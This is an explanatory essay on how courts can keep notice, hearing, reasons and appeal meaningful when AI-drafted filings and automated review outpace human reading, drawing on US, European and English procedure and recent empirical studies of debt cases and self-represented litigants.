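# How courts can preserve procedural fairness when automated tools outpace human review

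## What makes a court procedure fair?

Procedural fairness is the requirement that people affected by a decision get notice, a chance to be heard, an impartial decision-maker, reasons and a way to challenge the result. It is called procedural due process in American law, the right to a fair trial in European human-rights law, and natural justice in older common-law usage. It concerns how a court reaches a decision, and a procedure can be fair or unfair regardless of whether the decision is correct.

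Courts developed these requirements over centuries when people wrote documents about as fast as other people could read them. Software now drafts claims, helps enter them in court records and prepares research for judges, and it can produce text far faster than anyone can check it. How much this harms fairness depends on what the requirements are and what they are for.

### The elements and their legal sources

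Notice means telling a person that a case exists, what it is about and how long they have to respond. A chance to be heard means being able to present facts and arguments to the decision-maker, in writing or in person. An impartial decision-maker has no stake in the result and has not decided the case beforehand. Reasons show the losing party the basis for the decision. A way to challenge the result, by appealing or by asking the same court to reopen the case, lets someone correct it. All of this takes people's time, which is why the speed of automated tools matters.

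In the United States the source is the Constitution. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government, and the Fourteenth forbids the states, to take life, liberty or property "without due process of law". Neither lists any steps, so judges supplied them. The fullest list comes from *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which the Supreme Court required a hearing before officials could cut off welfare payments. As the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) restates it, the hearing must include:

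- timely notice with reasons
- an opportunity to confront opposing witnesses and to speak
- a lawyer, if the person wants to retain one
- an impartial decision-maker
- a decision resting only on the law and the evidence at the hearing
- a statement of reasons

An appeal is missing from the list. American civil litigants get their appeals mostly from statutes and court rules.

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, guarantees a "fair and public hearing within a reasonable time" before an independent and impartial tribunal. Its text does not mention a duty to give reasons, but the European Court of Human Rights reads one into the word "fair", along with two other requirements that its *Guide on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024) treats under separate headings. Adversarial proceedings allow each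 side to see and answer what the other puts before the court. Equality of arms means that neither side has to argue its case at a substantial disadvantage. Because Article 6 also treats delay as a form of unfairness, a court that slowed everything down to protect careful reading would eventually breach it.

Common-law natural justice has two old rules, that nobody may judge their own case and that the judge must hear both sides. English judges applied them to public officials as well as courts. In *Ridge v Baldwin* (1964), the House of Lords held that a police authority could not validly dismiss its chief constable without hearing him. The duty to give reasons developed later and less fully. In *Doody* (1993), a case about life prisoners, the Lords said that English law recognised no general duty on public authorities to give reasons, though they found such a duty on the facts.

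### How much procedure is enough?

No court can give every dispute a full trial. American judges decide how much process a person is due with a test from the case of George Eldridge, who had received Social Security disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, collected reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote to him that his disability seemed to have ended, giving its reasons and inviting a reply. He replied, but the agency did not change its conclusion, and he received notice that his payments would stop. He could still have an oral hearing, with back pay if he won, but he would have to wait more than a year for it, and he wanted the hearing before the payments stopped.

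The justices refused, by six votes to two, to require a hearing before Eldridge's disability benefits were stopped. Their test requires a court to weigh the private interest at stake; the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take that interest away, and the probable value of additional safeguards; and the government's interest, including the expense and administrative work of more procedure. The majority thought Eldridge's interest weaker than that of the families in *Goldberg*, because disability benefits do not depend on need. They also thought the risk of error lower, because doctors' written reports can settle a medical question, while letters cannot settle whether a witness is honest. They weighed these points against the cost of holding many more hearings and of paying ineligible people while they waited. Justice Brennan, dissenting, called the majority's claim of limited hardship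 speculative. Eldridge's family had lost their house to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and were all sleeping in one bed.

The two sides also disagreed about the error rate. Eldridge's supporters pointed out that 58.6% of appealed reconsideration decisions were reversed. The government counted all benefit denials, left out mistakes the agency itself corrected within a couple of months, and arrived at 3.3%. The Court treated such figures as relevant but not controlling. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) places much more weight on error rates for automated systems, arguing that an agency that adopts an AI tool without measuring its errors cannot do the weighing because it has no error rate to consider.

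Reduced to arithmetic (and the Court insisted that the judgment is more than arithmetic), the test favours an extra safeguard when

*d × H > c*

where *d* is the drop in the chance of a wrongful result per case, *H* is the harm one such result does, and *c* is the cost of the safeguard per case.

When a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, a court can enter a default judgment without deciding the merits. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles County Superior Court had granted a default judgment. They found that 4% had defects so serious that the court should have refused. Court attorneys spend about four minutes on each file, while the research assistants who did the audit averaged 14.1. Suppose that reading at the slower pace would catch all of the files that should have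 been refused. Then *c* is 10.1 minutes and *d* is 0.04, so slow reading is justified if a wrongful judgment does more harm than the loss of about 4.2 hours of attorney time (10.1 ÷ 0.04 ≈ 250 minutes).

In an experiment with 66 law students, the same researchers found that an AI assistant that flagged problems and cited the passages that showed them made reviewers 25.9% faster and 6.0% more accurate on the average legal requirement. At that speed, the slow reading takes about 10.4 minutes and the threshold falls to 2.7 hours. If the court worked without the assistant but creditors' drafting software doubled the share of bad files to 8%, the threshold would fall to 2.1 hours. Both changes strengthen the argument for checking, although the law and the sums at stake stay the same. The argument would weaken if software screened out most bad files before an attorney saw them. Leaving 1% of files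 bad, for example, would raise the threshold to about 17 hours. These figures are rough and assume that court attorneys would work at the students' pace.

AI may not make checking cheaper. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, expects it to let courts and the public question large records at much lower cost. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, accept that it may save time but warn that people can lose that time double-checking its output and correcting its errors.

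The three-factor test fits a lawsuit between two private parties less neatly than a benefits decision. In *Connecticut v. Doehr* (1991), where a plaintiff had attached a man's home before trial, the Supreme Court focused mainly on the plaintiff's interest where it would usually consider the government's burden. Notice has a separate test, from *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank* (1950), which requires a method reasonably calculated to reach the person. *The New Due Process* (Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer, 2026) argues that outside areas like these, the doctrine has almost never addressed ordinary civil cases, because judges treat the formal opportunity to defend oneself as sufficient even where most defendants cannot use it. The three factors are therefore more useful for thinking about court automation than for predicting what a judge would order.

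### Two reasons for having procedure

Under the *Mathews* test, procedure matters because it prevents errors. When two people know different things about a debt, a judge usually gets a better picture by hearing both. But the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw objected early on, as Ho and colleagues recall, that a narrow focus on accuracy leaves out other concerns in the due process tradition. Because a court uses force against people, it owes them some part in the decision whatever the outcome. Even a defendant who owes every dollar is entitled to be told about the case, to speak and to get an answer.

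*Procedural Justice* (1975), by John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, describes psychology experiments that used simulated disputes to separate control over the decision from control over the process, meaning who presents the evidence and arguments. Participants were fairly willing to let a third party decide, but they rated procedures as fairer when the disputants kept control of the presentation. This held to a large extent for losers as well as winners. Thibaut and Walker's explanation was that people want to present their own case because they expect a fairer result from it.

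E. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler argued in *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988) that a hearing also shows people that the group counts them as full members, so respect and even-handedness matter in themselves. Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this idea in 1990. Students gave their opinion on a work target before the experimenter set it, afterwards, or not at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, as Thibaut and Walker would predict, but those who spoke when it could no longer change the target still rated the procedure fairer than those who had no say.

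That last result means that a polite hearing with no influence on the decision can leave people feeling fairly treated, so satisfaction surveys cannot replace a check on accuracy. People also need a hearing even when the decisions are accurate, because software that got every debt right without letting any debtor speak would serve only one of the two purposes of procedure.

### One debt claim, from filing to appeal

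Debt suits are a large part of the work of American civil courts, with up to 4.7 million filed in 2022, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Surge to Pre-Pandemic Highs* (2025). In an ordinary case, a debt buyer (a firm that buys unpaid accounts from lenders) sues a woman in Los Angeles for $3,000 over an old credit card. Automated tools can enter her case through the parties' drafting, the registry's processing and the judge's chambers.

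A debt collection case begins when the collector's lawyer drafts a complaint. Under California law, it must include the balance when the lender wrote the account off, the date of the last payment and every later owner of the debt. Large creditors have long produced such papers in bulk, and Marcus and colleagues describe tools that range from simple form-filling programs to sophisticated AI. Cheaper drafting makes smaller debts worth suing over, as Engstrom explains in The New York Times' *It's Easier Than Ever for Debt Collectors to Take Consumers to Court* (2026). One buyer, LVNV Funding, filed nearly five times as many cases in 2025 as in 2019 in the four states with data, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026). It is unclear how much of the national rise is due to AI, which the National Center for State Courts has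 raised only as a possible partial cause.

The complaint goes to the registry, the court office that receives filings and keeps the record (in the United States, the clerk's office). Staff give it a number and open a docket, the official list of every document and event in the case. Software can do much of this work by reading each incoming document, identifying its type and entering it on the docket. A wrong entry matters because everyone involved later in the case relies on the docket.

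The next step is service, the formal delivery of the papers to the defendant, which is supposed to give her notice. Some process servers swear to deliveries they never made. This fraud is common enough in debt cases to have a name, "sewer service".

If the papers do reach her, she has 30 days to file a response. Marcus and colleagues estimate that roughly nine in ten debt defendants never answer, and that about 70% of cases end in default judgment. Defendants who don't answer get no case conference or hearing. The firm requests judgment, and only the court checks its claim, by reading a file that averaged about 55 pages in the Los Angeles sample. Worledge and colleagues tested an AI assistant meant to help the court's staff attorneys with this review before a judge signs.

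If she does answer, she will probably do so as a self-represented litigant, a party without a lawyer, since fewer than 4% of people facing debt suits have one. The judge then begins case management, which means controlling the timetable, documents and steps from filing to final order. If the court holds a case conference for a claim this small, the judge meets both sides before trial to settle the issues, evidence and timetable. She might say there that she paid off the card years ago, and the judge might tell the firm to produce the account statements. At the hearing she can repeat this under oath and question the firm's witness.

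The judge then decides, with any help available in chambers. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges in December 2025. Of the 112 who replied, more than 60% had used an AI tool in their judicial work, mostly for legal research, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Judges with strong views on AI may have been more likely to answer, and federal judges hear few cases like hers. State courts are trying such tools too. The Pulitzer Center reports that court attorneys in Riverside County, also in southern California, have been testing an AI clerk called Learned Hand, mainly to draft the research memos that judges use to decide cases.

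An order against her lets the firm collect, often by garnishment, which takes part of her wages before she receives them. If she took part in the case, she can appeal. In a California claim of this size, she has 30 days from formal notice of the judgment to do so. If she never knew of the case, she can instead ask the same court to set aside the default judgment. In California, someone sued by a debt buyer must make this request within 180 days of first learning of the suit and within six years of the judgment. Some people learn of a debt only when they find money missing from their pay. The Pew Charitable Trusts describes a Michigan woman who lost a quarter of her wages for more than eight weeks over a five-year-old utility bill she did not know she owed.

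## Which safeguards depend on people having time to notice errors?

At nearly every stage of a civil case, the rules entitle someone to see a document and object to it within a set period. If that person doesn't object in time, the case proceeds as though they had read the document and found nothing wrong. A woman who first learns of a debt judgment when money is taken from her pay has therefore already lost several chances to point out a mistake.

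The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which many states have used as a model, cover these stages mainly in Titles II (Commencing an Action), III (Pleadings and Motions), V (Disclosures and Discovery) and VII (Judgment). The Civil Procedure Rules of England and Wales leave more of the work to court staff. The table follows a case from filing to appeal, with federal time limits unless marked as English.

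| Safeguard | Who should notice an error, and what they see | Time allowed | If nobody acts | Can the result be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry check | A clerk, who sees the form of the paper | No set period | The paper goes on the docket | Yes, a judge can strike the paper or dismiss the claim |
| Service and notice | The clerk sees the server's affidavit; the defendant sees the papers if they arrive | 90 days to serve; England, four months | With a sworn proof of service on file, the case heads for default | Yes, but the defendant must first find out |
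| Response | The defendant, who sees the complaint | 21 days from service; England, 14 days from service of the claim's details, or 28 if the defendant files an acknowledgment | The plaintiff can obtain a default | Yes, for good cause before judgment and on narrower grounds after it |
| Case conference | The judge and both sides, who see the claims, defences and proposed timetable | Schedule due 90 days after service or 60 after the defendant appears, whichever is earlier | The judge sets the schedule from the papers | Yes, for good cause and with the judge's consent |
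| Hearing | The judge and the opponent, who see witnesses and exhibits | As long as the judge allows | The evidence goes unchallenged | Sometimes, by a new trial or an appeal |
| Drafting and signing an order | The judge, or a clerk for a fixed sum, who sees a draft | No minimum | The order takes effect | Yes, by the three routes below |
| Correcting a clerical slip | Anyone who compares the order with what the judge decided | No limit, in either system | The wrong text stands | Yes, with little formality |
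| Motion to reopen | The losing party, who sees the judgment and the file | 28 days for a new trial; up to a year for mistake, new evidence or fraud | The judgment stays final | Yes, though collection can continue meanwhile |
| Appeal | Appeal judges, who see the trial record | 30 days, or 60 if the federal government is a party; England, 21 days | The judgment stands | Rarely |

### Filing, service and response

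Federal court clerks check very little at filing, and nobody at that stage checks whether the claim is true. Under Rule 5, the clerk must not refuse a paper solely because it is in the wrong form, and under Rule 4 the clerk must issue any summons that the plaintiff has completed properly.

Texas court clerks confirm that each electronic filing meets minimum standards before they accept it. By the time the courts turned to automation, filings were arriving faster than clerks could process them. *AI Readiness for the State Courts* (2025), a guide from the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), reports that the software they bought got about 60% of its decisions right before training on local data. Based on an interview with the Texas courts' director of information services, the guide says the software is now more accurate than human staff, but it gives no error rate for either. Staff still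 had to review the software's approvals, and because it ran all weekend, they arrived on Monday to two and a half days' worth of approved filings. They told the court that they always felt behind. Automation had shortened the wait for acceptance but moved the backlog to the people who handled the filings next. The court now runs the software only during business hours.

Service of court papers relies on an honest report from the person who delivers them, whom the plaintiff usually chooses. Any adult who is not a party can deliver the papers, and the server's own affidavit serves as proof of delivery. A clerk can see that an affidavit lacks a date or misspells a name, but not whether anyone knocked on the door. A defendant whom the server never visited would know that, but has no reason to look at the affidavit. In England the court normally posts the claim form itself, and under rule 6.14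 the form counts as served on the second business day after posting, whether or not anyone has opened it.

Later papers in a federal case go through the court's electronic filing system. Service on a registered user is complete when the paper is filed, unless the filer learns that it did not arrive. A party who misses the first papers and never appears can be held in default, and after that she gets only papers that make a new claim against her.

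A defendant who does receive the papers has 21 days to answer, however long the complaint is. Rule 8 requires her to admit or deny each allegation, or to state that she does not know, and it treats anything she fails to deny as admitted, except the amount of damages. Under Rule 12, she also loses some defences, including improper service, if she leaves them out of her first motion or answer. The complaint is supposed to be short and plain, but if it isn't, it is up to her to read it and ask the judge to order a clearer one or allow more time.

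Short deadlines also apply after the defendant answers the complaint. Rule 36 lets one side send the other a list of statements to admit, and any statement that goes unanswered for 30 days counts as admitted. The federal rules normally cap written questions at 25 per party but set no national cap on these requests, although Rule 26 lets a court impose one. Shortly before trial, each side lists its exhibits, and the other loses most objections it doesn't raise within 14 days. In ten eight-hour working days, a lawyer doing nothing else could spend one minute on each of 4,800 exhibits.

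If the defendant does not answer, Rule 55 requires the clerk to enter a default on proof of the failure to respond, and then to enter judgment if the plaintiff swears to a fixed sum. Lee and Cantone (2024), in *Default and Default Judgment Practices in the District Courts*, asked federal courts about their practices. In one large court, staff only compare the amount in the plaintiff's affidavit with the amount in the complaint. The plaintiff supplied both numbers, so the comparison catches a typing mistake but not a false balance.

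Court software already tracks some of these deadlines. The federal docket system can list every case in which the time to answer has passed. Lee and Cantone found courts in 53 districts ordering plaintiffs to explain delays in serving papers or seeking a default. They quote orders from Tennessee and New Jersey that require the plaintiff to request a default or risk dismissal. Such orders keep cases moving, but they don't help the court find out why the defendant hasn't responded.

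### Conferences, hearings and recommendations

Before a judge sets the timetable, Rule 26(f) requires the parties to confer and then submit a written plan within 14 days. Rule 16 then allows the judge to hold a conference to narrow the issues, remove frivolous claims and cut repetitive evidence. That conference is often the first time anyone can ask a question about the case and get an immediate answer. A lawyer who has not read a software-drafted complaint will struggle to explain which of its claims matter.

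The conference is optional, however, because Rule 16 lets the judge write the schedule from the parties' plan without meeting them. McCalla (2025) recommends a scheduling conference in every civil case, partly to curb abuses in the exchange of evidence. Rule 26 also exempts some cases from the parties' own meeting, including government suits to collect student loans or recover benefits and suits by prisoners without lawyers. Many of the people in those cases have nobody to check the papers for them. Under the recent Rule 16.1, a judge who handles a large group of similar lawsuits together should hold an early conference, and the parties should say how and when they will exchange the factual basis of their claims.

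Rule 1.4 requires English judges to manage cases actively, but they can do much of this on paper. Rule 3.3 lets a judge make an order without hearing anyone. A person affected by the order then has seven days, unless the judge sets another period, to ask the court to change it or set it aside.

At a hearing, follow-up questions can expose a mistake that nobody spotted on paper. A witness who swears that an account is unpaid may turn out never to have seen the account. Hearings occupy everyone for as long as the testimony lasts, so a busy judge has reason to hold fewer or shorter ones, and Rule 78 lets federal courts decide motions without one. On a motion for summary judgment, which ends a case without trial when the important facts are not in dispute, Rule 56 lets the judge consider only the material the parties cite. If one side fails to address a fact properly, the judge may treat it as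 undisputed. Without a hearing, catching errors therefore again depends mostly on how carefully the opposing party reads the filings.

Federal judges can pass work to magistrate judges, junior judges whose larger decisions are recommendations. Rule 72(b) gives the parties 14 days to file specific written objections to a recommendation. Rule 72(a) sets the same deadline for objections to smaller pretrial orders, and a party who misses it cannot challenge the defect later. In *Thomas v. Arn* (1985), the Supreme Court concluded that Congress had not required a district judge to review findings that neither side had objected to. A recommendation can therefore become a judgment without a second judge reading it closely.

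### Orders, corrections and appeals

The winning side often drafts the court's order. In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), the Supreme Court criticised trial judges who sign a winner's proposed findings word for word, but it still treated such findings as the judge's own. No federal rule sets a minimum time for a judge to read a draft. Rule 58 requires the clerk to prepare, sign and enter certain judgments, including those that award only a fixed sum, promptly and without waiting for the judge.

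Rule 62 normally blocks the collection of a money judgment for 30 days. But an injunction, which orders someone to do something or stop doing it, isn't paused unless the judge grants a pause. A business ordered to stop selling a product must therefore comply while its lawyers are still working out whether the order is correct.

Clerical slips are the easiest errors to fix. Rule 60(a) lets the court correct one whenever anybody finds it, although the trial court needs the appeal court's permission once an appeal is under way. Rule 40.12 of the English rules similarly allows the correction of an accidental slip "at any time". These powers cover an order for $30,000 where the judge decided on $3,000, but not a decision that was itself wrong. Using them requires knowing what the judge meant, which is harder to establish when software wrote the order. If a program inserts the wrong figure and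 the judge signs without noticing, one side could call the figure a slip because the judge never chose it, and the other could call it the decision because the judge signed it. The dispute would be easy to settle if the judge had announced the intended figure in court or written it down before opening the draft.

For substantive errors, the losing party has 28 days after judgment to seek a new trial or a change to the judgment under Rule 59. After that, Rule 60(b) lets the court reopen a case for mistake, new evidence, fraud, a void judgment and a few other reasons. Every Rule 60(b) motion must come within a reasonable time, and those based on mistake, new evidence or fraud must also come within a year. New evidence counts only if the party could not have found it through reasonable diligence in time for the 28-day motion. A mistake on page 40 of a filing that nobody had time to read would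 probably fail that test, because the party already had the filing. The party could plead excusable neglect instead, but the judge need not accept it. Filing a Rule 60(b) motion does not by itself stop the winner from collecting on the judgment.

English courts are more generous to some defaulters. Under rule 13.2, a court must set aside a default judgment that the claimant obtained too early, such as before the time to respond had run out. Under rule 13.3, it may set aside other default judgments if the defendant has a real prospect of winning, and it considers how promptly the defendant applied.

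Appeal judges can study a case more closely than most trial judges, but they work from the trial record and mostly consider points the parties raised in the trial court. The time limit for appealing usually runs from the entry of the judgment, whether or not the loser has heard about it, and courts can enforce it strictly. In *Bowles v. Russell* (2007), a federal judge had given Keith Bowles, an Ohio prisoner, 17 days to file an appeal when the law allowed only 14. Bowles filed on the sixteenth day. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that he was too late, even though he had met the judge's deadline.

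### What the rules take for granted

For most of the history of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the effort of writing limited how much the other side had to read. Under Rule 11, signing a paper certifies that the signer has made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. An opponent who finds a fault and wants a penalty must write a separate motion, serve it and wait 21 days before filing it, during which the signer can withdraw the paper and avoid the motion. The judge can also act without a motion. This arrangement is tolerable when both sides have spent hours on the paper. Linna and Linna cite a system that cut the time a junior lawyer needed to respond to a complaint in high-volume litigation from 16 hours to three or four minutes. If the other side needs an hour to check the response, checking has gone from one-sixteenth of the writing time to 15 to 20 times the writing time.

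Checks on paper also work best when errors are visible in the documents. Lee and Cantone reproduce a form on which the federal court in Los Angeles lists reasons for refusing a default judgment. Most of these can be seen in the file itself, such as a missing declaration, a name that differs from the complaint, or an amount larger than the plaintiff first claimed. People who are careless about facts are often careless about these details too, so the details are a rough guide to whether the facts are right. But if a program fills in both the complaint and the affidavit from the same wrong database entry, the two will match, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

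Later checks catch fewer errors when they rely on the same false affidavit as earlier ones. Suppose a clerk, a judge and an appeal court each miss 20% of errors. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same error only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they all rely on the same affidavit and would overlook the same errors, together they still miss 20%, as many as one of them would alone.

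Correction procedures deal with one judgment at a time. Rule 60 relieves a party from a judgment when someone brings the problem to the court or the court notices a mistake. It includes no step for finding other people with the same problem. That matters less when mistakes are unrelated, as when a tired clerk misreads a date. But when one defect in a rule, dataset or program produces the same error in many cases, each affected person has to discover it separately.

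Several of the time limits make sense only if the opponent reads everything. A large company can pay people to read, and two companies can often agree on more time. But most debt defendants never answer, and silence from someone who never saw a claim is no evidence that the claim is right. When a lawyer overlooks one request for admission in a list of 600, the lack of a response is only weak evidence that the statement in it is true.

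Correction periods protect people fully only if the order does little harm before they read it. The 30-day pause on collecting a money judgment gives a represented party time to react, but it has already ended for someone who learns of the judgment from her employer or bank. Any mistake in the judgment has then taken effect before anyone noticed it, and correcting it means getting money back from the other side.

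### What happens when volume doubles?

If filings double while the number of clerks, lawyers and judges stays the same, how well a safeguard works depends largely on what happens when the responsible person does not find time to act.

Deadlines that treat silence as consent fail most easily. They include the time to answer a complaint, respond to requests for admission, object to exhibits and object to a magistrate judge's order. When a party misses one, the rules supply an answer or close off the objection. The registry check is just as vulnerable. An overloaded clerk may hold filings in a queue, which delays everyone, or approve them after a glance, which leaves a docket that looks as reliable as before. Signing is vulnerable for the same reason, since a signature looks the same whether the signer read for ten seconds or an hour. Motions to reopen and appeals also have deadlines, and they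 depend on someone having already found the error.

Conferences and hearings weaken more gradually. A judge with twice as many cases can hold half as many conferences per case, or make each one half as long. The parties get less of the judge's attention, but those who still get a conference can ask questions and correct misunderstandings. Service also weakens because there are more affidavits to verify, though a delivery that actually happens gives the same notice regardless of volume. The power to correct clerical errors remains available because it has no deadline, but it is useful only after someone has compared the order with the decision.

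Impartiality does not depend on pace. A judge with a financial stake in one party must withdraw whether the court has ten cases or ten thousand. The duty to give reasons, where it applies, also stays the same, and a judge who cannot meet it in time must delay the decision. Linna and Linna link reasons to scrutiny of the judgment by the public and, through appeal courts, by the parties. That scrutiny depends on readers, and reasons become less useful for it if software can write a convincing explanation for a decision that nobody has thought through. A court can therefore formally satisfy the duty while losing much of its value as a check.

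Some existing rules protect the person at risk when nobody acts. Other parties can ignore a request for evidence until someone signs it. A plaintiff who fails to serve the papers within 90 days generally faces dismissal or a new deadline. Under Rule 55(d), a court can enter a default judgment against the federal government only if the evidence satisfies it, even if the government's lawyers never respond. An ordinary debtor has no equivalent protection under the federal rules, which let the judge decide whether to hold a hearing to test the plaintiff's allegations.

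### Did courts ever check everything?

One objection to this analysis is that courts have never read everything and judges have complained about their workload for generations. History supports this objection. Lee and Cantone reprint part of a 1935 debate among the lawyers who drafted Rule 55. Their chairman, former attorney general William Mitchell, said "the courts are overworked" and wanted clerks to enter judgments for fixed sums because this would save a judge five or ten minutes. The four-minute file reviews in Los Angeles show that such cases still get little reading.

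People have also overwhelmed courts without AI. In testimony that became public in 2010, Jeffrey Stephan of the lender GMAC Mortgage described signing about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month, or about one a minute over 160 working hours. Courts accepted affidavits signed this way for years.

More than half of the 88 federal districts that answered Lee and Cantone give default judgments more judicial attention than the rule requires, so courts have not become steadily less careful. Clerks enter these judgments as the rule provides in 36 districts. In 34 a judge decides all of them, and in another 18 the clerk's office could enter them but almost never does. Judges can give defaults this extra attention partly because such requests are rare in many districts, which is much less true of state courts that handle consumer debt.

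The objection is largely right for undefended debt claims. Nobody was reading them closely before, and an assistant like the one Worledge and colleagues tested could make things better. But even for these claims, the old justification for leaving judgments to clerks has become weaker. George Wickersham, another former attorney general in the 1935 debate, accepted the practice because the defendant "retains a remedy" and could ask the court to reopen the case. That remedy helps only a defendant who learns of the judgment in time, and faster filing doesn't make that more likely.

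The larger change is in defended cases. Courts didn't have to check everything in these cases because a motivated opponent did it for them, and the effort of writing filings limited how much the opponent had to check. Bulk filers escaped that limit years ago by using templates, but only for nearly identical cases. Current AI tools can produce a different, plausible argument for every case, and a party with a grudge and no lawyer can use them as easily as a large creditor can. The opponent can also use AI to read filings, which may restore some of the balance between two well-funded companies. A tenant or small business without such a tool must read many more pages in the same 21 days.

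## What happens to error correction when documents arrive faster than people can read them?

An overloaded court office either lets documents wait, so errors stay uncorrected for longer, or reads each one faster and misses more errors. Complaints and court statistics reveal delays but not hurried reading. American federal courts now receive far more documents from people without lawyers, yet finish those people's cases about as quickly as before, so hurried reading is the more likely problem there, although nobody has measured it.

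### More cases, and more in each case

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examines more than 4.5 million federal civil cases from fiscal year 2005 onwards, excluding prisoners' cases and organised mass litigation. For almost two decades, self-represented litigants appeared in about 11% of these cases. Their share was 11.4% in 2023, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The number of cases involving them rose from an average of 23,210 a year before 2023 to 41,490 in 2025. The growth came from self-represented plaintiffs, while the number of self-represented defendants fell slightly.

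The increase also varied by type of case. Shah and Levy found that the self-represented share rose steeply in types where people had often represented themselves before 2022, such as civil rights, foreclosure and employment discrimination, but barely moved in types where they rarely had, such as patents and product liability. Easier drafting would produce this pattern, because writing the complaint is much of the work in a simple case, while a patent case needs experts and months of evidence.

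The researchers matched the cases to 46 million docket entries to see what happened after filing, with full coverage in 54 of the 94 federal districts. An entry can be a motion, a response, an order or a hearing notice. Self-represented cases averaged 16.9 entries in their first 180 days before AI tools spread, and 23.3 if filed in the second quarter of 2025. Because the number of cases had also nearly doubled, the total per court was 158% above its earlier average. The average for cases with lawyers also rose, from 18.2 entries to 22.5.

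The 158% figure covers only self-represented cases, about one in six civil cases. Total civil filings in 2025 were 14.4% above their earlier average. Combining that with the entries per case gives a rise of roughly 43% in early docket activity across all civil cases. This estimate is rough because it mixes a national yearly count with one quarter's entries from 54 districts. The number of entries also doesn't measure reading time, since an entry might be a one-page notice or a 300-page exhibit, and some are the court's own orders.

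Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, counted about 2.8 million filings from 2008 to 2025 and found nearly the same change. The share of plaintiffs without lawyers rose from 11.33% before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to 16.94% after it, and reached 22.3% in the last quarter of that period. Its yearly increase went from less than a tenth of a percentage point to about three points. Both studies use the same federal database, so their agreement shows that the counting is sound but does not add a second set of observations.

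State courts hear most American cases and publish much less. Their civil filings rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, mainly because of contract disputes, according to Law360 Pulse's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*.

### How much of the text comes from AI?

Shah and Levy also drew 200 complaints at random from each year between 2019 and 2026 and ran them through a commercial AI-text detector made by Pangram Labs. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. The flagged share then grew every year, from 1% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in the first months of 2026. With only 200 complaints a year, the true figure for 2026 could be between about 13% and 24%. The sample includes complaints from both lawyers and self-represented people. It probably contains too few from self-represented people, because the public archive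 it came from depends on uploads by users who are disproportionately attorneys, journalists and researchers.

AI detectors look for habits of style, which are hard to spot in legal writing because lawyers use a narrow vocabulary and repeat standard passages. Companies may also have trained their detectors on few legal documents. Stanford University researchers studying four state courts found that one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, depending on its settings. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, published in November 2026, describes how they addressed this problem. They collected filings in which judges had found invented citations, since AI had certainly helped to write these, and estimated how many new filings resembled them more closely than they resembled filings from before ChatGPT.

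By that measure, AI-assisted drafting in the Santa Clara complaints rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) gives a similar figure for San Francisco and notes that both figures exclude debt collection. Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026) reports that the share among self-represented people in Santa Clara rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, and about a third of lawyers' complaints also showed signs of AI. These estimates are probably low because the comparison filings came from people careless enough to submit false citations, and people who edit AI text thoroughly leave fewer of the same signs.

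Cohen-Sasson used a simpler method on 12,842 complaints by self-represented litigants in civil rights cases and a broad group of other cases under federal statutes. The method scores each complaint on how little its sentences vary in length, how often it uses words typical of chatbots, and how varied its vocabulary is. Some complaints from before 2022 also score highly, so Cohen-Sasson subtracts them. That leaves 13.9% of free-form complaints and 4.3% of those on court forms, which have less room for AI prose.

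These percentages come from different courts and methods, so they are not directly comparable, but all three methods found a steep rise. None of them would be safe for judging a single filing. Even a detector that works well on one kind of text can fail on another. *SnapJudge* (2026) tested a recent version of Pangram's detector on AI-written mathematical proofs, and the detector caught only about a third of them when it received text extracted from PDF files. Even a perfect detector would not tell a registry clerk whether a document is wrong, because AI text can be right.

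### Did AI cause the increase?

Shah and Levy call their study descriptive. Everyone with an internet connection gained access to the same tools at the same time, so no unaffected group of courts or litigants exists for comparison. Shah and Levy can show only that the rise is unlike anything in the preceding two decades and is hard to explain without AI. Cohen-Sasson also reports associations and makes no causal claim.

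Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, the sharpest criticism, offers two other explanations. The first is that household debt climbed after 2021, and people who fall behind get sued and can't afford lawyers. This fits the data poorly, because self-represented defendants became slightly less common, though hardship could still produce more plaintiffs, such as homeowners trying to stop a foreclosure. The second is that in 2025 the federal consumer protection agency dropped or rolled back 42 enforcement actions and the Justice Department's civil rights division froze new lawsuits, which left more people to sue for themselves. That may account for part of the jump in 2025, but the self-represented share had already reached 14.5% in the fiscal year that ended in September 2024.

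Georgetown Law also distrusts the detector, because the accuracy test that Shah and Levy cite did not use legal text and other detectors have wrongly flagged writing by people who use English as a second language. The detector wrongly flagged only one of 800 older complaints, which partly answers this objection. But that result doesn't show how much AI text the detector missed, so the 18% figure may be too low.

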